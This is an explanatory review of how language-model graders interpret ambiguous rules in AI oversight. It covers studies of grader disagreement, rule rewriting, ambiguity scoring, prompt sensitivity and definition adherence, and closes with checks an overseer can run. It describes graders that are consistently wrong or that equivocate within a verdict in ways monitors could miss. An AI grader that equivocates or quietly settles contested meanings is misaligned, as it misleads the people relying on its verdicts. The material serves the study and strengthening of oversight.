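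A grader can wrongly approve the photograph for quite different reasons.

| Fault | How the grader reads "consent" | What exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently wrong | In the treatment sense every time | Comparing its verdicts with the officer's |
| Inconsistent | In the treatment sense on some attempts and the GDPR's on others | Repeating the question |
| Equivocates within a verdict | In the GDPR's sense in the rule, but in the treatment sense in the record | Comparing the definition it gives with the evidence it accepts |

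A consistently wrong grader and an equivocating one could both write that the assistant complied because the rule allows photographs taken with consent and the patient consented by holding out her arm. They can be told apart only by asking what "consent" means in the rule. The consistently wrong grader would give the definition used for treatment, while the equivocating grader would give the GDPR's definition and still accept the outstretched arm as consent.

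The studies in this section concern broad moral terms, policy language, everyday meanings in contracts and definitions of labels. None of them gives a grader a word with two established technical senses, so they apply to the photograph only by analogy.

### How often graders disagree about a rule

He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They asked five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. They measured disagreement by entropy,

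D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With yes-or-no verdicts and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. That share was above 85% for two rules, one requiring a response to recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requiring it to show a desire "solely for humanity's benefit". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result from Clifford and colleagues, who found that different systems applying the same constitution agreed only 73% of the time.

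Counting any dissent as disagreement makes small differences between judges look large. If each of five judges independently gave an odd answer 13% of the time, the panel would disagree on half of the conversations. The figures above 85% are harder to dismiss because they are close to 94%, the rate at which five judges would disagree if they tossed coins.

These figures show that graders disagree, but word meanings may not be the main cause. Many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a response explains how to sort a spreadsheet, one grader may fail it for not recognising a right to equality, while another passes it because nothing in it conflicts with that right. Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies, as He and colleagues note.

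Judges can also misread a rule in the same way. He and colleagues instructed the judges to read rules once narrowly and once broadly, and selected the conversations where the two readings led to opposite verdicts. Without any instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad verdict on average. If a rule's author had meant the narrow reading, the panel could have agreed on the wrong verdict, and its entropy of zero would not have revealed the error.

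### Telling graders how to interpret a rule

Courts use general principles of interpretation to limit disagreement. He and colleagues turned 12 of these principles into instructions for graders and tested them on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules on which the graders disagreed most. On every rule, disagreement was at or near its highest when the graders had none of these instructions. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

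Allowing fewer interpretations can increase disagreement, although He et al. argue that it can't. Suppose nine of twelve interpretations lead to "complies" and three to "violates", so D is 0.81. Ruling out six of the nine leaves three on each side and raises D to 1.

General instructions also don't show which technical sense an author meant. A grader told to read "consent" narrowly would probably judge the photograph correctly, because fewer things would count as consent, but could misjudge the case of the seriously ill trial patient.

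### Rewriting the rule

Changing the rule itself reduced disagreement much more. For this experiment, a single Qwen model judged each conversation under all 12 instructions, and He and colleagues treated the results as verdicts from 12 interpreters. A smaller Qwen model then rewrote five rules on which these interpreters often disagreed. In one version, the researchers gave it three difficult conversations, had it propose ten rewrites, and kept the one with the least disagreement, repeating this for up to ten rounds. In another, they trained the smaller model with a reward for agreement and for staying close to the original text.

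The table shows the best rewrites and the average entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject of the rule | Original wording | New wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | "must discourage and oppose" | "must not promote or condone" | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Privacy, family and property | "must respect" | "must not infringe upon" | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | "must respect the right" | "must not contain any content that violates the right" | 0.317 | 0.051 |
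| Threats to humanity | "must minimize overall threats" | "must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks | "must minimize long-term risks" | "must prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by between 72% and 95%. The first three rewrites replace a duty to do something with a ban, which probably explains much of their success. For example, a cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't condone it. The new rules are easier to apply because they require less, and they still don't define "privacy".

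Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most found no substantial change in meaning for these rewrites. But opposing torture is a different duty from not condoning it. He et al. give the torture rule as an example of a subtle change, although they swap the old and new versions in their discussion.

The results also don't show that different models would agree on the new rules, because all 12 interpreters were the same model. More importantly, the method doesn't reward a rewrite for matching what the author meant. In the clinic, changing "taken with the patient's consent" to "taken with the patient's consent to be photographed" might end all disagreement by settling on the wrong sense. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule reflects its author's intention.

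### Measuring ambiguity with test cases

Dong and colleagues developed DELTA, which scores a policy by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases. Each rater says whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rater's judgement is

x = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2,

and the disagreement on that case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

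where x̄ is the average judgement. DELTA averages d over all the cases. If 20 of 30 raters say that the clinic's rule permits sending the photograph and 10 say that it prohibits it, x̄ is 0.67 and d is about 0.89.

The two questions matter because a policy may not cover a case. Dong and colleagues give the example of a student who uses AI to quiz herself under a rule against using AI for homework. A rater may answer no to both questions, which makes x equal to 0.5. If every rater does this, d reaches its maximum of 1 even though nobody disagrees. A high score can therefore mean that the rule doesn't cover the case, so it helps to report differences between raters separately from individual raters' indecision, as the formula allows.

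Finding enough people and cases is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built an automated version. GPT-5 receives two policies at a time and invents cases that comply with one but violate the other. It then invents raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes a paragraph about each rater's values and concerns, then judges the cases from that rater's point of view. Without the paragraph, the simulated raters' answers were too similar.

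To validate the scores, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies and collected 20 real campus controversies. Thirty Americans, divided evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged the cases under each policy. The rank correlation between the automated and human scores was 0.48. With only 20 policies, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.76, so the method may work well or hardly at all. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 did much worse, even when the prompt told it to imagine cases and people with different views.

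In a second test, the researchers constructed ten policies that should produce agreement and ten that should produce disagreement, whatever their wording suggested. DELTA separated the two groups perfectly, while the direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse order. This shows that direct ratings can be wrong when a policy's wording sounds decisive, but the researchers designed the set to expose that weakness, so an independent test would be more convincing. For real disputes, they cite work by Hall and Paschal in which a model's scores on a clarity rubric predicted which prediction-market contracts people would later contest, with an AUROC of about 0.75.

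DELTA can show that a rule can lead to inconsistent verdicts, but not which verdicts are wrong. It also can't distinguish raters who understand a word differently from raters who want different outcomes. An administrator and an activist might agree about what "harassment" means and still disagree about whether a university should punish it. A better test of the clinic's rule would use raters from different professions, such as nurses and data-protection officers, and ask them what the rule requires rather than what it should require.

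Simulated raters may also understate disagreement among people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' answers were broadly similar to people's but varied less.

### When the form of the question changes the verdict

*Prompting from the bench* tested models' consistency and their agreement with people, using 138 imaginary insurance claims in which coverage depends on the ordinary meaning of a word such as "accessory". Fifteen models answered nine versions of each question. Some versions reversed the order of "yes" and "no", and others asked whether the model agreed that the customer was not covered.

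In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim, at least one version of the question produced a different verdict from the others. When the question changed from whether a model agreed that the customer was covered to whether it agreed that the customer was not covered, the share of claims judged covered moved by 44 percentage points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and by 46 points for a variant trained to follow instructions. Three models gave the same verdict on all 138 claims when asked the simplest version of the question.

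Some of the inconsistency comes from difficulty with negation, not from uncertainty about the word. In one version, the model had to say whether it disagreed that the customer was not covered, which is hard for people too. But even without the four versions that most often produced odd answers, only a third of the combinations had a unanimous verdict.

The researchers compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 people. GPT-4 did best on the simplest version, where its answers explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought each claim was covered (R² = 0.60). Even with the best possible cutoff, GPT-4 predicted the majority's view only 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". In one claim, an artist's cracked bathtub leaked paint, and her policy covered a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but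 only 17% of people agreed.

Most of these models had little training beyond learning to predict text and follow instructions, and all of them are now old. *Prompting from the bench* describes a follow-up by Petersen and colleagues in which GPT-5 with reasoning was much less sensitive to the form of the question, but its answers still didn't match people's well. A more capable grader may therefore give consistent answers that are still wrong, and repeating the question would no longer reveal the problem.

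*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues more optimistically that models can accurately simulate people's answers to legal tasks, and that users can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to rely on the model. Measuring uncertainty would help with an inconsistent grader, but not with one that is confidently wrong every time.

### Whether graders use the definitions they receive

An obvious remedy is to put the author's definition in the rubric. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on tasks that included sorting posts into hate speech, offensive content and normal content. The models received no definitions, correct ones, or definitions swapped among the labels. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means perfect answers and 0 means guessing. The second column gives a range because three of the experiments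 included correct definitions.

| Model | No definitions | Correct definitions | Swapped definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.13 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.12 | 0.05 |

Correct definitions always helped, but sometimes by only 0.01, and the scores varied considerably between experiments. In the last column, a model that fully followed the swapped definitions would average slightly below zero, because the answer key kept the original labels. GPT-4 scored 0.27, so it must often have used the labels' usual meanings despite the definitions in its prompt. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, swapping the definitions lowered its score only from 0.83 to 0.74.

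Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on the definitions they receive, but these figures suggest that models also rely heavily on what they learned in training. A grader would then be consistently wrong if a rule used a word in an unusual sense. Newer models are better at following unusual definitions, since GPT-6-astra followed nearly all of the strange ones in Wu and Xiao's test. Refusing a swapped definition may also be sensible, because the swap looks like a mistake. GPT-4 declined to answer when it received plainly wrong definitions in the sentence task.

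The study excluded cases where experts defend different definitions of the same word, because a change in the score would be hard to interpret in those cases. It therefore did not test whether a grader follows one legitimate definition of "consent" as readily as another.

### When no single sense is correct

All of these remedies depend on the rule having one correct reading. Some rules have none, because a key word has several legitimate senses. Ambiguity collapse occurs when the model picks one of those senses without saying so. In the clinic's photograph case, "consent" has one correct sense, so the case is not an example. It would be one if the clinic's doctors and lawyers had never agreed on what "consent" should mean in the rule and the grader chose for them.

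Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide the possible harms into three levels. At the process level, people lose the chance to deliberate, and the power to settle a word's meaning passes from judges or officials to the companies that build the models. At the output level, a value judgement can look like a fact. A manager who asks a model for the most "qualified" applicant may not realise that it has ranked productivity above teamwork. A "yes" or "no" verdict also hides the fact that a case was close. At the ecosystem level, one model's choices can spread. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its interpretation of the word becomes part of their dataset, and later researchers treat it as the truth.

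The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. Its examples make a good case that models choose among contested meanings, but they don't show how often this happens or how much harm it does.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also criticise He and colleagues' approach, which they say treats disagreement between graders as noise. They argue that when graders disagree about "humanity's benefit" in 85% of conversations, the rule requires them to make a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Making every grader agree would conceal that choice. Which view is right depends on the rule. The officer who wrote the clinic's rule had one sense in mind, so disagreement about the photograph means that some graders are mistaken. Nobody has a comparable answer for "humanity's benefit", and rewriting that rule until graders agree means making policy.

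Still, choosing one sense is often useful, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept. Training requires a verdict on each response, and people can plan around a rule only if they can predict how a grader will apply it. For example, a grader that listed five meanings of "harmful" for every message would not help a moderator.

Some rule writers leave rules open on purpose, because an open rule can cover technologies that nobody foresaw, give judges discretion, or let opponents sign the same agreement. But Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements didn't win more support across opposing groups in four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria. In a British experiment, strong agreement was less common and lukewarm agreement more common when statements were more ambiguous, while opposition hardly changed. These are correlations from public discussions, and they may well not hold for diplomats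 drafting a treaty.

An author who leaves a word's meaning open usually expects particular people to settle it later. In law, courts settle it, and they publish their reasons, follow earlier decisions and hear appeals. He et al. point out that constitutional AI has nothing comparable, which makes leaving a rule open riskier there than in law.

### Checks for an overseer

Only some of a grader's faults show up as disagreement, and none of these studies examined whether graders equivocate within a single verdict, so an overseer needs several checks.

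1. **Compare the grader with the author.** Write cases in which the possible senses lead to opposite verdicts, like the photograph, and have the rule's author judge them before seeing the grader's answers. This is the most direct way to find a consistently wrong grader. Twenty correct verdicts in a row would still leave room for an error rate of up to about 14% on such cases, with 95% confidence.

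2. **Change the definition.** Put the GDPR's definition in the rule in place of "consent", then the NHS's. The verdict on the photograph should change from "violates" to "complies". If it doesn't, the grader is not using the definition. Both definitions are real, so the grader has less reason to resist than it had with the swapped labels.

3. **Change the question.** Ask whether the action complies and, in a separate conversation, whether it violates the rule. Repeat this with the options reversed and the rule paraphrased, and record how often the final verdict changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a moderation system that sends a case to people when paraphrases of the same policy produce different verdicts.

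4. **Match the evidence to the definition.** Have the grader quote the rule's definition, divide it into parts, and quote the line of the record that satisfies each part. For the photograph, it would need a line showing that the patient knew about the software company. Then give each part and its quotation to another grader without the word "consent". An outstretched arm would be poor evidence that the patient knew about the company, so this check can expose equivocation that a fluent explanation would hide.

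5. **Allow other answers.** Let the grader say that a rule doesn't apply or doesn't settle the case, and send the unsettled cases to whoever has authority over the rule. A sudden fall in their number after a model update may mean that the new grader has started to settle them itself.

6. **Check every rewrite.** After changing a rule to reduce disagreement, ask the author to judge the same cases again under the new wording. If any of the author's verdicts change, the rewrite has changed the rule as well as clarifying it.
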